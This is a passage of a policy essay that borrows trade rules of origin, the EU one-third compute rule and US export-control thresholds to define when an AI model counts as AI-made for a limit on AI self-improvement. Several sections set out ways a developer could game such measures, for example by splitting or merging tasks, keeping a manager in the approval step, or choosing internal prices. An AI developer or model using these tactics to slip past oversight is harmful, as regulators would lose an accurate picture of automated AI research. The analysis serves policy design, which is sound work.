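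An inspector can check a yarn-forward rule without much theory, because a spinning mill has spindles, buys fibre by the tonne and sells a similar weight of yarn. For the chocolate rule, an officer can open a sack to see whether it contains cocoa beans. Both rules also benefit from using a list of tariff headings that officials drew up largely for other purposes, so whoever gave cocoa paste its own heading was probably not trying to influence decisions about where chocolate comes from.

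The rules that negotiators write on top of the list are less neutral. Whole fresh fish falls under heading 0302 and fish fillets under 0304. The TPP rule for fresh tilapia fillets requires only a change of heading, so a plant that fillets imported tilapia makes an originating product. The rule for fresh salmon fillets requires a change of chapter, which filleting doesn't produce, so fillets the same plant cuts from imported salmon don't qualify. Within a single subheading for hake fillets, the stricter rule applies to only two named species. Filleting probably doesn't transform one hake more than another, so it's more likely that some country's fishing industry wanted protection for those two species.

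### Why the WTO could not harmonise its rules

WTO members began harmonising their non-preferential rules in 1995 and still had not finished two decades later. The WTO agreement gave the job to a technical committee of customs experts and set a sensible order for the work. The committee would first define wholly obtained goods and the minimal operations that never confer origin. It would then go through the Harmonized System sector by sector and decide which changes of heading or subheading amounted to a substantial transformation. Where the codes could not express the transformation, it would use percentages and named processes. The experts had two years and three months to finish, after which members would check that the results were consistent with one another.

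The programme stalled partly because the agreement called for each country to apply the same rule for every non-preferential purpose. A government content with a loose rule for "made in" labels may want a strict one to stop producers dodging anti-dumping duties. With a single rule for both, a technical question about almost any product could turn into an argument about anti-dumping. Members disagreed about whether the harmonised rules should bind anti-dumping authorities. They also disagreed about individual products, including whether assembling a machine from imported parts should confer origin, because each government could see which answer would help its own industries.

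These negotiators had an agreed list of goods, a body of experts and a timetable, and they still failed because too much depended on the answers. Negotiators of an AI limit would start without a list, and more would depend on the result, since a company might lose permission to train its next model. Smaller groups have done better. Morley reports that by 2013 the World Customs Organization's database held 218 preferential agreements, each with working rules of origin. A few governments, or even a few frontier companies, could probably agree on a first set of AI rules more easily than the whole world.

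### A list of tasks for AI research

The most literal AI counterpart of the Harmonized System would be a list of product types, such as text collections, base models, assistants and agents. A tariff-shift rule on that list would show that a new type of product had been made, but not whether people or AI systems had made it. Every model trained from text would pass, including Model C and any model that agents had built alone.

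A list of tasks is more promising, because a rule can name a task and then depend on who performed it. The research group Epoch AI published a first version of such a list in June 2026, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. Its closest entry to a frontier AI researcher includes analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

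Epoch AI's researchers compiled over sixty narrower tasks from published work and their own brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers carrying out training runs and deploying finished systems. Its subcategories, which contain the individual tasks, include monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping models available to users. The three levels are much like chapter, heading and subheading. Each category also has its own inputs and outputs. "Run", for example, might start with a benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of results.

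The researchers split a task whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times. They took particular care with tasks that call for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe. They also considered arranging the tasks by stage of development, from pre-training to post-training to inference, which would have been closer to a list of products. They decided against this because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear under several stages, and because real training does not divide neatly into stages.

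They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. In September 2026 Anthropic applied the same scale to its own work. The resulting R&D Automation Index is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two measure how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

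The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them task categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The table combines Epoch AI's definitions with Anthropic's results for August 2026. The figures for "collaborates" and below follow from the report that more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher.

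| Rating | What it means | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | About 26% |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | About 64% or more |
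| 0 to 2 | AI does nothing, is occasionally handy, or speeds up work that a person mostly drives | Under 10% in total |

The share of work that AI led had been below 1% in February. It rose very quickly, as work crossed the line between collaborating and leading, which is the line a process rule would most naturally use. Most of the work is still just below that line, in tasks where a person and an AI each do a substantial part.

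### Trying a process rule on the models

A process rule should name the step that matters most to the purpose of the limit. The choice of research direction is a strong candidate. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, gives it as an example of a consequential decision that could pass to AI as it moves from collaborating to leading. A first draft might read: "A model is AI-made if AI led the choice of research direction." The regulator could define "led" as a rating of 4 or 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

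Model A is probably human-made under this rule, because people at companies like its developer still made the higher-level research choices in 2026. The amount of code agents wrote doesn't matter. A definite answer is some progress, since the substantial transformation test gave no clear one for Model A. But the answer depends entirely on which task the rule names. If it named writing code instead, the same model would be AI-made.

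Evidence from ordinary coding work suggests that this choice would often decide the outcome. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A rule based on planning would therefore credit the person, while a rule based on execution would credit the AI.

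Under the draft, it is unclear who chose Model B's research direction. People led the base model and agents led post-training, presumably including the choice of training methods. If "research direction" means the direction of the whole project, people chose it when they decided to build the model and hand the last stage to agents. If each stage has its own direction, AI chose one of the two, and the draft has no rule for combining them.

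A rule modeled on yarn-forward could fix this: "A model is human-made only if people led the choice of research direction in pre-training and in every later stage." Under this rule, Model B counts as AI-made. A final week of human-run fine-tuning would not change that, and neither would dividing the agents' work into smaller stages, because each stage would still have to qualify. The process rule is clearly better here than the test of the last substantial transformation, which either tactic could defeat.

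Under this remedy, a model that people had otherwise built would become AI-made if agents chose the methods for one minor stage, such as adjusting the model's tone. A workable rule would therefore need some tolerance for small stages, and developers would argue about what counts as small. The remedy would also leave Model C human-made, since people directed all of its training. To classify Model C as AI-made, the rule would have to name another process, such as writing the training text, much as a yarn-forward rule names spinning as well as sewing.

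Naming a decision as the process creates a deeper problem. Epoch AI's scale separates "collaborates" from "leads" partly by whether a person makes the decisions or supervises and approves the output. This works for coding, where writing a program and approving it are different jobs. When the task is itself a choice, making it and approving it can be almost the same job. Suppose an agent proposes five research directions and recommends one, and a manager accepts. One reviewer could say that the manager made the decision, and another that the agent led the task and the manager approved it. A company that wanted its models to count as human-made would only need to keep a manager in the approval step.

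### Tasks that change or disappear

Trade lists go out of date too. The TPP's rules refer to the 2012 edition of the Harmonized System, and the World Customs Organization has issued newer editions since. The WTO agreement calls for a mechanism to update the harmonised rules when technology changes production. A list for AI work would probably go out of date sooner, because AI's share of the research at Anthropic changes far faster than a process like cocoa grinding.

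Automation also gives people different work, some of it new in kind, instead of simply giving them less. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, calls this the central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that developed in the 1980s around computer control of dangerous systems. For example, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Employees had turned to what the study calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents were doing. Anyone drawing up a task list a few years earlier would have had little reason to include this work.

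Other tasks may vanish. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems might not need if they can communicate in other ways. Its researchers also warn that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of tasks based on human workflows would miss what mattered. The choice of research direction could disappear like this if agents ran a hundred thousand small experiments and scaled up whatever worked, without any human or AI choosing a direction. The first draft of the rule would wrongly class the resulting model as not AI-made, because no AI had led the named task, even though this is the case that worries people most.

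Careful drafting can prevent this. The WTO agreement requires origin rules to state what confers origin, and allows statements of what does not confer it mainly as clarification. The second draft takes this positive form by stating what people must have done for a model to count as human-made. If nobody chose a direction, the developer cannot show that people did, and the model fails. But a model that a human team built through many small, unplanned steps could also fail, and the regulator would have to decide whether to accept that.

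### Ratings that depend on the rater

Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and invites others to find better methods, such as internal benchmarks. It also notes that even a perfect list of tasks would be only a starting point, because someone would still have to measure how AI performs on each one. People dispute customs classifications too, but both sides can examine the goods. Two people who read the same record of a conversation between a researcher and an agent may honestly disagree about who led.

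Having one Claude model investigate and another rate, as Anthropic does, is practical for 15,000 tasks, and it applies one standard more evenly than hundreds of employees rating their own work would. But both models come from the same developer, so the second may share the first one's misjudgements. The results could also be sensitive to small differences in standards, because so much of the work is rated "collaborates". A rater who moved a quarter of that work up one level would raise the share of work that AI leads from 26% to about 42%.

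An error of that size matters less in an index that tracks change. If Claude always somewhat overstates AI's contribution, the figures for February and August are both too high, but the steep rise between them is still real. A legal rule needs the level to be right, at least near the threshold, because a company could lose the right to use a model over an error. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards the measurements as prototypes and that comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent verification. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data, as it has done to some extent with METR.

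### Companies that write their own list

An intergovernmental body produces the Harmonized System, so a chocolate maker can't change the code for cocoa paste to suit itself. Anthropic compiled its list of tasks from its own records and had its own models rate them. Nothing suggests that it acted in bad faith, and publishing the results gave outsiders information they would otherwise have lacked. The index currently carries no penalty, but if a limit depended on it, the company would have a reason to describe tasks differently. It could split a task that people led into ten small ones, which would lower AI's share of the total without changing anyone's work. It could also merge "choose a research direction" into a larger task called "plan the quarter's research", which a person would almost certainly lead.

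Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated to slow frontier development. The shift could reflect a real change in how those companies use AI, but an outsider looking only at the index could not easily distinguish that from a change in labels.

Epoch AI's list avoids some of this conflict because the limit would not apply to Epoch AI. But its researchers worked from publications and discussion, and they ask people inside AI companies to point out errors and omissions. They also admit that it would be tricky to establish which tasks AI would have to automate before research began to accelerate out of control. The percentage of all tasks that AI leads is therefore a poor guide to danger, because AI could lead half the tasks while people kept the few that mattered, or lead only those few.

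A regulator could combine the two approaches by writing and revising the list itself while requiring companies to supply records of what their staff and agents do. Customs authorities work in much this way, with traders supplying the facts and officials controlling the codes. The regulator would need people who understand frontier research well enough to notice when a company has divided a task for convenience, and most such people work for the companies it would regulate.

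## Value-added percentages: counting shares of cost

A regulator who distrusts a company's list of tasks can check its accounts instead, as under a value-added rule. Trade agreements call the originating share "regional value content", which can be a percentage of either the product's price or its cost. Nobody has to decide when one product becomes another, and most of the figures come from invoices and payrolls that the company already keeps.

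### Three formulas and one bicycle

Negotiators can set a minimum share of value added locally or, as Morley explains, a maximum share of foreign materials. Four amounts go into the usual formulas:

- *V* is the value of the finished product, usually its price as it leaves the factory.
- *N* is the value of the non-originating materials in it.
- *O* is the value of the originating materials in it.
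- *C* is the net cost, which is the producer's total cost minus marketing, after-sales service, royalties, shipping and packing. Profit isn't a cost, so it is left out too.

Suppose a factory sells a bicycle for $500, and the origin rule requires 40% local content. The price covers $260 of foreign parts, $90 of local parts, $60 of local labour and overheads, $40 of marketing and shipping, and $50 of profit. The net cost, which excludes marketing, shipping and profit, is $410.

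| Method | Formula | Result for the bicycle | Meets 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-down | (V − N) ÷ V × 100 | (500 − 260) ÷ 500 = 48% | Yes |
| Build-up | O ÷ V × 100 | 90 ÷ 500 = 18% | No |
| Net cost | (C − N) ÷ C × 100 | (410 − 260) ÷ 410 = 37% | No |

The bicycle is the same in every row. Build-down starts from the whole price and removes only the foreign parts, so the advertising and the profit count as local. If an advertisement let the factory charge $600, the build-down figure would rise to 57% with no extra work on the bicycle. Build-up undercounts the local work because it gives the factory no credit for assembly.

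Negotiators adjust the thresholds to the calculation method. Many product rules in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) require 60% regional value content when the calculation starts from the price, but only 50% when it starts from net cost. A percentage therefore means little without the formula used to calculate it.

### Thresholds in use

China uses build-down with a 30% threshold for some goods. Under the General Administration of Customs' *Provisions on the Standards for Substantial Changes in the Non-Preferential Rules* (2024), officials normally look for a change of four-digit heading, and they use percentages or named processes where a change of heading would not reflect a substantial change. They value foreign materials at their import cost, including insurance and freight, and count materials of unknown origin as foreign.

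That last detail would matter a great deal for AI, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where AI-written pages carry no reliable mark. Under a Chinese-style rule, a developer who couldn't say whether people or models wrote a batch of text would have to count it as AI-written. This would be harsh, but it would give developers a reason to keep better records.

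Some percentage rules measure physical quantities instead of money. Global Affairs Canada's *Appendix I to Annex C* contains the product rules for Canada's agreement with Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. One of the rules for caustic soda limits certain foreign materials to 40% of the price. But the limit for petroleum products made by blending is 25% by volume, and one way for whisky to qualify as originating allows foreign spirits to supply no more than 10% of the alcohol. A fall in the price of foreign oil doesn't change its volume, so limits on physical quantities avoid some of the problems that prices cause.

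The best-known content rules are those for cars in the USMCA. A passenger car must reach 75% regional value content by the net cost method. Under a separate labour-value rule, 40% of its value (45% for a light truck) must come from work paid at an average of at least $16 an hour. Carmakers can meet up to ten of those percentage points with their North American spending on wages for research and information technology. Wiseman (2026), in *US, Canada, Mexico begin bumpy negotiations to renew North American trade pact*, describes the aims as raising factory wages and keeping Chinese products from crossing the region's borders duty-free.

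These thresholds are still in force, but their future is uncertain. At the agreement's first joint review, on 1 July 2026, the United States refused to renew it in its current form. The agreement remains in force during talks, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) confirms that the review did not change the rules of origin. The United States wants to change the rules for cars, but Vanguardia's *Estados Unidos aplaza ajuste de reglas de origen del sector automotriz* (2026) reports that its trade representative postponed that discussion until after the congressional elections of 3 November. In early November, Mendoza's *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (2026) still described the pact as in force until 2036 but not renewed.

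A percentage threshold is easy to renegotiate because each side can estimate what another five points would be worth to it. An AI limit that required, say, 50% human content would face pressure to renegotiate whenever a company came close to the threshold.

### Which inputs enter the sum

The materials in these formulas are those that become part of the product. Indirect materials, such as looms, fuel, gloves and electricity, help to make the product but don't end up in it. Trade agreements generally treat them as originating, no matter where they come from. A Canadian mill can therefore weave on German looms without losing any Canadian content. The build-down formula doesn't subtract the cost of the looms, so the part of the cloth's price that covers them counts as Canadian.

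Similarly, the origin of labour normally depends on where the work is done and not on who does it, so a Polish engineer in a Canadian mill adds Canadian value. The USMCA's labour-value rule is unusual because it depends on the workers' pay, but even that rule doesn't depend on their nationality.

The rule about labour doesn't carry over to AI, because people and agents work side by side and location doesn't distinguish their work. An AI rule would have to sort work by who did it, which ordinary origin rules deliberately ignore.

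### Whether AI help is a material, a tool or labour

AI-written training text fits best as a material because it determines so much of what the model can do. One could object that the text isn't inside the finished model, since training uses it to adjust the weights and then discards it, much as a kiln burns fuel to fire a pot. But switching the kiln from gas to electricity barely changes the pot, while replacing a library of chemistry papers with a library of poems produces a very different model.

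Coding agents look more like tools. An agent that speeds up a training program is like a better loom, since no part of the agent ends up in the new model. This reading is the closest to trade law, but it gives an absurd result when used to limit self-improvement, because the agents' work never counts as AI content. A model that agents designed, coded and trained from start to finish would have 100% human content if people had written its training text.

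The remaining possibility is that agents are workers. They take a request, decide how to carry it out and return a result, and OpenAI already reports their effort in workdays. But trade law credits labour to the place where it happens, so calling agents workers wouldn't by itself make their work count as AI content. Legislators would have to add a provision that ordinary origin law lacks, for example that work by an AI system counts as non-human wherever it takes place and whoever requested it.

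Some contributions don't fit neatly into any of these categories, and a company that could choose the category would choose the one that counted least. An agent might write a short program that produces ten million arithmetic exercises for the next model to practise on. The agent did the work, the program is a tool and the exercises are a material. In reinforcement learning, a model may grade another model's answers. The grades never appear in a training library, but they help determine which behaviour training strengthens.

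### Human content of the three models

Applied to models, the build-down formula is the total cost minus the cost of AI contributions, divided by the total cost. The result can be called human content, and the rest AI content. Model A cost $1,000 million, including $50 million to run its agents, so its human content is 95%. Model B had the same total cost, but its agents cost $20 million, so its human content is 98%. Model C cost $10 million, including $3 million for AI-written text, so its human content is 70%.

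Other counting rules produce very different figures. The table leaves a gap where the description of a model doesn't supply the numbers.

| What the rule counts | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, with agents treated as tools | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Cost, subtracting agents' running costs and AI-written text | 95% | 98% | 70% |
| The same, but subtracting the whole cost of any AI-led stage | 95% | 90% | 70% |
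| Staff pay as a share of staff pay plus agents' running costs | 75% | – | 100% |
| Workdays | 25% | – | 100% |
| Lines of code | 10% | – | 100% |

If the minimum were 50% human content, Model A would easily pass when measured by cost but fail when measured by workdays or code. If it were 75%, as it is for cars, Model C would fail when measured by cost, even though people did all the research and programming. Model C ranks last in the first three rows and first in the others.

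Most of Model A's 95% comes from computing. Its training and experiments used $800 million of chip time, which is neither human work nor AI assistance in any ordinary sense. Build-down leaves that money in the human share because the rule doesn't subtract it, just as the bicycle's advertising counted as local. A build-up rule that credited only staff pay would give Model A 15%. Leaving out chip time gives 75%, which seems a fairer picture of what the company paid for human work and AI assistance.

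For Model B, the choice between 98% and 90% depends on how to count the $80 million that the AI-led stage cost beyond the agents. Trade practice favours 90%. If a foreign factory makes a gearbox, the importer must count its full price as foreign, including the factory's machines and electricity. By the same reasoning, the AI-led stage should count in full. Even 90% is far above any threshold a regulator would be likely to choose, though the AI-led stage produced most of the model's gain.

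### The figures that laboratories report

OpenAI had 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August 2026, which makes the human share about 24%, close to Model A's. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, so the human share was above half. A model that OpenAI began in April and finished in August would have crossed a 50% line partway through, and OpenAI could not have known at the start which side of the line it would end on.

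The comparison measures only running time, and it also leaves out how much help the agents needed. OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote. Counting workdays gives an hour a person spends choosing a project the same weight as an hour an agent spends testing it.

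In OpenAI's spending figures for the same staff, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If each researcher costs the company $2,000 a day, the human share of the combined cost is about 77% for the median researcher and 22% for the heavy user. The two could fall on opposite sides of any threshold between those shares, and the result for a model would depend on which of their projects went into it.

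Code gives the lowest human share of the common measures, less than 20% at Anthropic as of May 2026. But AI led only about a quarter of research and development work in August, according to Anthropic's automation index.

People can write more code even as their share of it falls. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Twenty percent of eight is 1.6, so the amount that people wrote themselves could have risen by as much as 60% while their share fell sharply. Some of the additional code was also work that would not otherwise have been done. Anthropic's example is a set of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which reduced a class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Under a rule based on lines of code, a company could lower the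 human share attributed to its model by having agents clean up old software that contributed nothing to the model.

### Cheap agents and internal prices

A rule of origin based on cost can understate AI's contribution, because agents do a lot of work for little money. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models with weaker ones, the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. The same hours of staff time would have cost $120,000 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. The rule would credit AI with only the $18,000, even though the agents designed every experiment.

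The gap will widen if agents keep getting cheaper. Suppose the price of an hour of agent work halves each year and a company responds by using twice as many hours. Its spending on agents and the AI content of its models stay the same, but each year agents do twice as much work as the year before. A fixed threshold would therefore allow more agent work each year without anyone amending it.

An AI developer also buys its agents' work from itself, so it has some freedom to choose the price. Model A's human content varies across three defensible prices. It is 95% if the company enters its agents at their running cost of $50 million. OpenAI's published figures instead use the price for outside customers. If that price were four times the running cost, the agents would enter at $200 million, the total would rise to $1,150 million and human content would fall to 83%. If the regulator valued each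 agent-workday at a human's pay for a day, the agents would enter at $450 million and human content would be 68%.

Customs officers face the same problem when a carmaker buys engines from its own subsidiary. If the relationship influenced the price, they can reject it and look at what unrelated buyers pay. A regulator could do this for a model that the public can buy, but not for one that the developer keeps for its own researchers, because nobody outside the company has paid for it. Unreleased models are often a company's most capable, so the method would work least well for the models that a limit on self-improvement most needs to cover. Even a fair price would measure only what an input cost, which can differ greatly from how much it contributed.

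### The capital share and other measures

A regulator could avoid pricing agents separately by measuring the share of a company's research budget that goes to equipment rather than people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose this capital share as one of several measures of how far AI has automated AI research. As agents take over work from people, spending should move from salaries to computing. Inspectors would not have to work out which chips were running agents and which were training models, because both count as capital.

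Model A shows how little agents can change the capital share. Computing of all kinds accounted for $850 million of its $1,000 million cost, a capital share of 85%. Without the agents, and with everything else unchanged, the share would have been 84%. The difference is small because training compute alone cost $600 million. Excluding that compute makes the change easier to see, with the capital share rising from 57% without agents to 63% with them. But a company could get the same rise by running more experiments that people had designed.

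The labour-value rule for cars has the same problem in reverse. Staff pay is 15% of Model A's cost, far below the 40% required for a passenger car, and would be only 16% if the agents had never existed. Computing makes up so much of the cost of frontier models that all of them would fail any rule requiring a large wage share.

Chan and colleagues propose the capital share as one of several measures of automation, not as a way to decide where a model came from, and they don't expect any single measure to track automation perfectly. Their other measures include the number of researchers, how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power and how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions. They argue that the measures are most useful together. For example, if AI were making more of the important decisions while people were also finding more defects in its work, that would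 be more worrying than either change alone. Knowing how researchers spend their time might also help a regulator distinguish between two companies with the same capital share, if researchers at one spent their days designing experiments while those at the other approved what agents had designed.

Chan and colleagues also consider who should collect the figures. Companies could track headcount, the capital share and how computing is divided fairly easily, while time allocation would take more effort. Because much of this information is commercially sensitive, governments could receive it in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Legislators could use totals to see how fast automation was advancing, but an official enforcing a limit would need figures for one company, and probably for one model. Chan and colleagues mention that policymakers may have to decide whether to require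 a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Such a requirement would in effect be a content rule, and it would need a formula.

### Europe's one-third rule

AI law already contains a percentage rule much like an origin rule, but it counts computing operations instead of money. The EU's AI Act gives duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. If another company modifies the model, someone has to decide whether that company has become the provider of a new one.

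The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make this depend on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential to cause harm on a very large scale). As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses computing power. The modifier becomes a provider if

*M* ÷ *T* > 1/3,

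where *M* is the compute used for the modification and *T* is the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the line is at 10²⁵.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. It chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more computing on a larger model. A company that exceeds the threshold takes on duties only for its own modification, such as documenting the new training data, but it takes on the full set of risk duties if the original model carried systemic risk. Splitting responsibility improves on the trade template, because customs law usually has to name one country for the whole product.

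The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its power to fine breaches of the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a legal update published three days earlier, treats the guidelines as current and lists no change to the one-third rule among that summer's amendments to the Act. Few companies are likely to exceed that threshold soon. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and most fine-tuning uses far too little computing to qualify.

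Compute is a better unit than money in some respects. Like the volume of petroleum, it doesn't shrink when prices fall, and a company can't alter it by changing what it charges itself. But it measures effort, not results. If a second company had carried out Model B's post-training, and compute were proportional to cost, the ratio would be 100 to 900, or 11%. That is well below a third, even though post-training raised the score from 44 to 60. The Commission could still find a significant change in capabilities, because the one-third figure is only an indicator, but it would then have to judge case by case.

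The question would not arise for the actual Model B, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after starting its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. A company's agents could therefore retrain its model for years without creating a new model under European law. This makes sense for a rule about which company is responsible for a model, but a limit on self-improvement would target this kind of retraining.

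Companies may also be able to avoid the rule by dividing the work. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications are added together. It is therefore unclear whether a company that used 20% of the original compute in March and another 20% in June would have become a provider, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a modifier that used 30% of the original compute and one that used 40% could both report a third and stay within the margin.

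The most useful part of the guidelines for an AI origin rule is the list of what counts as training compute in the most advanced models. A developer that trains on AI-written text that isn't public must count the compute used to generate it, including any samples it discarded. The compute behind public AI-written text doesn't count, because the developer may be unable to tell that text from other public text. In distillation, the compute used to train the parent model doesn't count either. Model C would therefore include the cost of generating its text but not the cost of training the model that wrote it. The calculation of its 70% human content already works this way, counting $3 million for the text and nothing for that model.

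Developers can leave out research computing that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as an exploratory project that leads to a more efficient training method. This exemption works like the trade rule on indirect materials, except that it requires humans to have done the learning. If AI agents run the experiments, read the results and change the training method themselves, the exemption no longer seems to apply. Developers would then follow the Commission's general rule and count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities.

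The Commission may not have intended to separate human research from AI research when it wrote this in July 2025, and nobody appears to have tested the wording. Read literally, though, it would require Model A's developer to count the $200 million of experiment compute along with the $600 million training run if agents drew the lessons from the experiments, but not if people did. Counting both would raise the model's training compute by about a third.

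## De minimis content and direct products: how export controls draw the line

US export-control officials have to decide when a foreign product has a strong enough connection to the United States for US law to apply to it abroad. They often use a percentage, as the European Commission does in its one-third rule, but they measure value instead of computing. For some products they ignore percentages and look at the tools used to make them. For weapons parts, a single controlled component can be enough for US law to apply.

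### Three uses of "de minimis"

The phrase comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Trade lawyers use it for three allowances that have little to do with one another:

- *Tolerance in a tariff-shift rule.* Many trade agreements forgive a small amount of foreign material that fails to change code, often up to 10% of the product's value. With that tolerance, a little Belgian bulk chocolate would no longer disqualify a Japanese chocolate bar.
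- *Duty-free parcels.* Some countries charge no duty on packages below a set value. The United States had an $800 limit until it suspended the exemption in August 2025.
- *The export-control threshold.* American export rules ignore a foreign product if its controlled American content is a small enough share of its value.

The export-control threshold is the useful one for AI because it determines whether a set of restrictions applies to a product at all. Below, *de minimis threshold* always means the export-control threshold.

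### The American calculation

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of commercial goods that also have military uses. Its rules apply to American goods wherever they go. Section 734.4 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* extends them to foreign products with enough American content. A foreign manufacturer does the calculation itself, for each destination:

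1. List the American items in the product and keep those that would need a licence if someone shipped them to that destination by themselves. These are the controlled content.
2. Value them at their fair market price in the country where the factory is.
3. Divide by the fair market price of the finished product in the country where it is sold, and multiply by 100.
4. Compare the result with the threshold, which is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Some items have no threshold, so any amount counts.

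Suppose a Swiss company sells a laboratory instrument for $200,000, and this kind of instrument needs a licence for the buyer's country. It contains three American parts.

| American part | Price | Needs a licence by itself? | Controlled content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | $36,000 | Yes | $36,000 |
| Processor board | $10,000 | Yes | $10,000 |
| Power supply | $14,000 | No | $0 |
| **Total** | **$60,000** | | **$46,000** |

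The controlled content is 46,000 ÷ 200,000, or 23%, so American export rules don't apply to the sale. They would apply if the power supply counted, because the figure would then be 30%. They would also apply if the instrument's market price fell to $180,000, which would raise the figure to 25.6% without any change to the machine.

For an embargoed country, 23% is over the limit. The total might also be higher, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* count even ordinary American goods as controlled content for certain sanctioned countries. The same instrument can therefore have different amounts of controlled content depending on its destination.

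A product that crosses the threshold becomes "subject to" the regulations. Its sale may still be legal, but the seller must check whether that particular sale needs a licence and whether an exception applies. A limit on AI self-improvement could also separate the question of whether a model is covered from the question of what its developer may do with it. If a model exceeded an AI-content threshold, its developer might need a safety assessment before using it for research, but could still sell it to the public as usual.

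The first step would also be worth copying. Export officials don't count unrestricted American parts, such as ordinary screws, and an AI rule could likewise leave out spell-checkers, autocomplete and other systems that no regulator would restrict by themselves.

### Software and technology

The calculation compares the value of American software with that of the foreign program containing it. It compares the value of American technology, meaning technical know-how such as designs and manufacturing methods, with that of the foreign technology that draws on it. Software that comes with a machine and is configured for it can count as part of the machine only if it is subject to the lightest controls. Other software needs a separate assessment.

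A foreign software company can include an estimate of all future sales in the value of its program. This is reasonable because software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, but it also makes the percentage easy to lower. If Model C's developer expected $60 million in sales, the $3 million of AI-written text would be 5% of the model's value instead of 30% of its cost. The developer would have to document the forecast, but forecasts for new AI products vary widely.

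Technology is hard to value because companies seldom sell it separately. A company must therefore send the Bureau a one-time report explaining its valuation before relying on the exemption for technology. If the Bureau does not respond within thirty days, the company can use its figures unless the Bureau later objects. This is much faster than getting a customs ruling, but it gives the company less assurance because the Bureau has not issued a decision.

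The treatment of design work is the hardest part of these rules to apply to AI. American content counts as part of a foreign machine only if it is essential to how the machine works, normally included in its sale, and shipped with it. Technology and source code used only to design or produce a machine or program don't count. A Swiss instrument based entirely on American blueprints could therefore have no controlled content.

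Applied literally, this rule would give all three invented models an AI content of zero, because neither the agents that helped build a model nor its training text ship with it. The result would change if the law treated a model as technology, because know-how "drawn from" American know-how counts. But a regulator who wanted a percentage would do better to write a separate counting rule, such as the cost rule that gives the three models 5%, 2% and 30%.

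### Looking at the tools

Many advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan and contain no American parts. The de minimis threshold doesn't cover them, but the factories depend on American machines and design software. The direct product rule, in section 734.9 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, covers certain foreign products because of the technology or equipment used to make them. Rules of origin, by contrast, don't count indirect materials such as looms.

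There are several versions of the rule for different products and buyers. The one for advanced computing chips applies when a chip meets three conditions:

- *How a factory made it.* Either the chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or an essential machine in the factory is. Testing machines can count as essential, and a machine built outside the United States counts if listed American technology lies behind it.
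- *What it is.* The chip matches one of the descriptions of advanced chips on the control list.
- *Where it is going.* For these chips, any destination in the world is enough.

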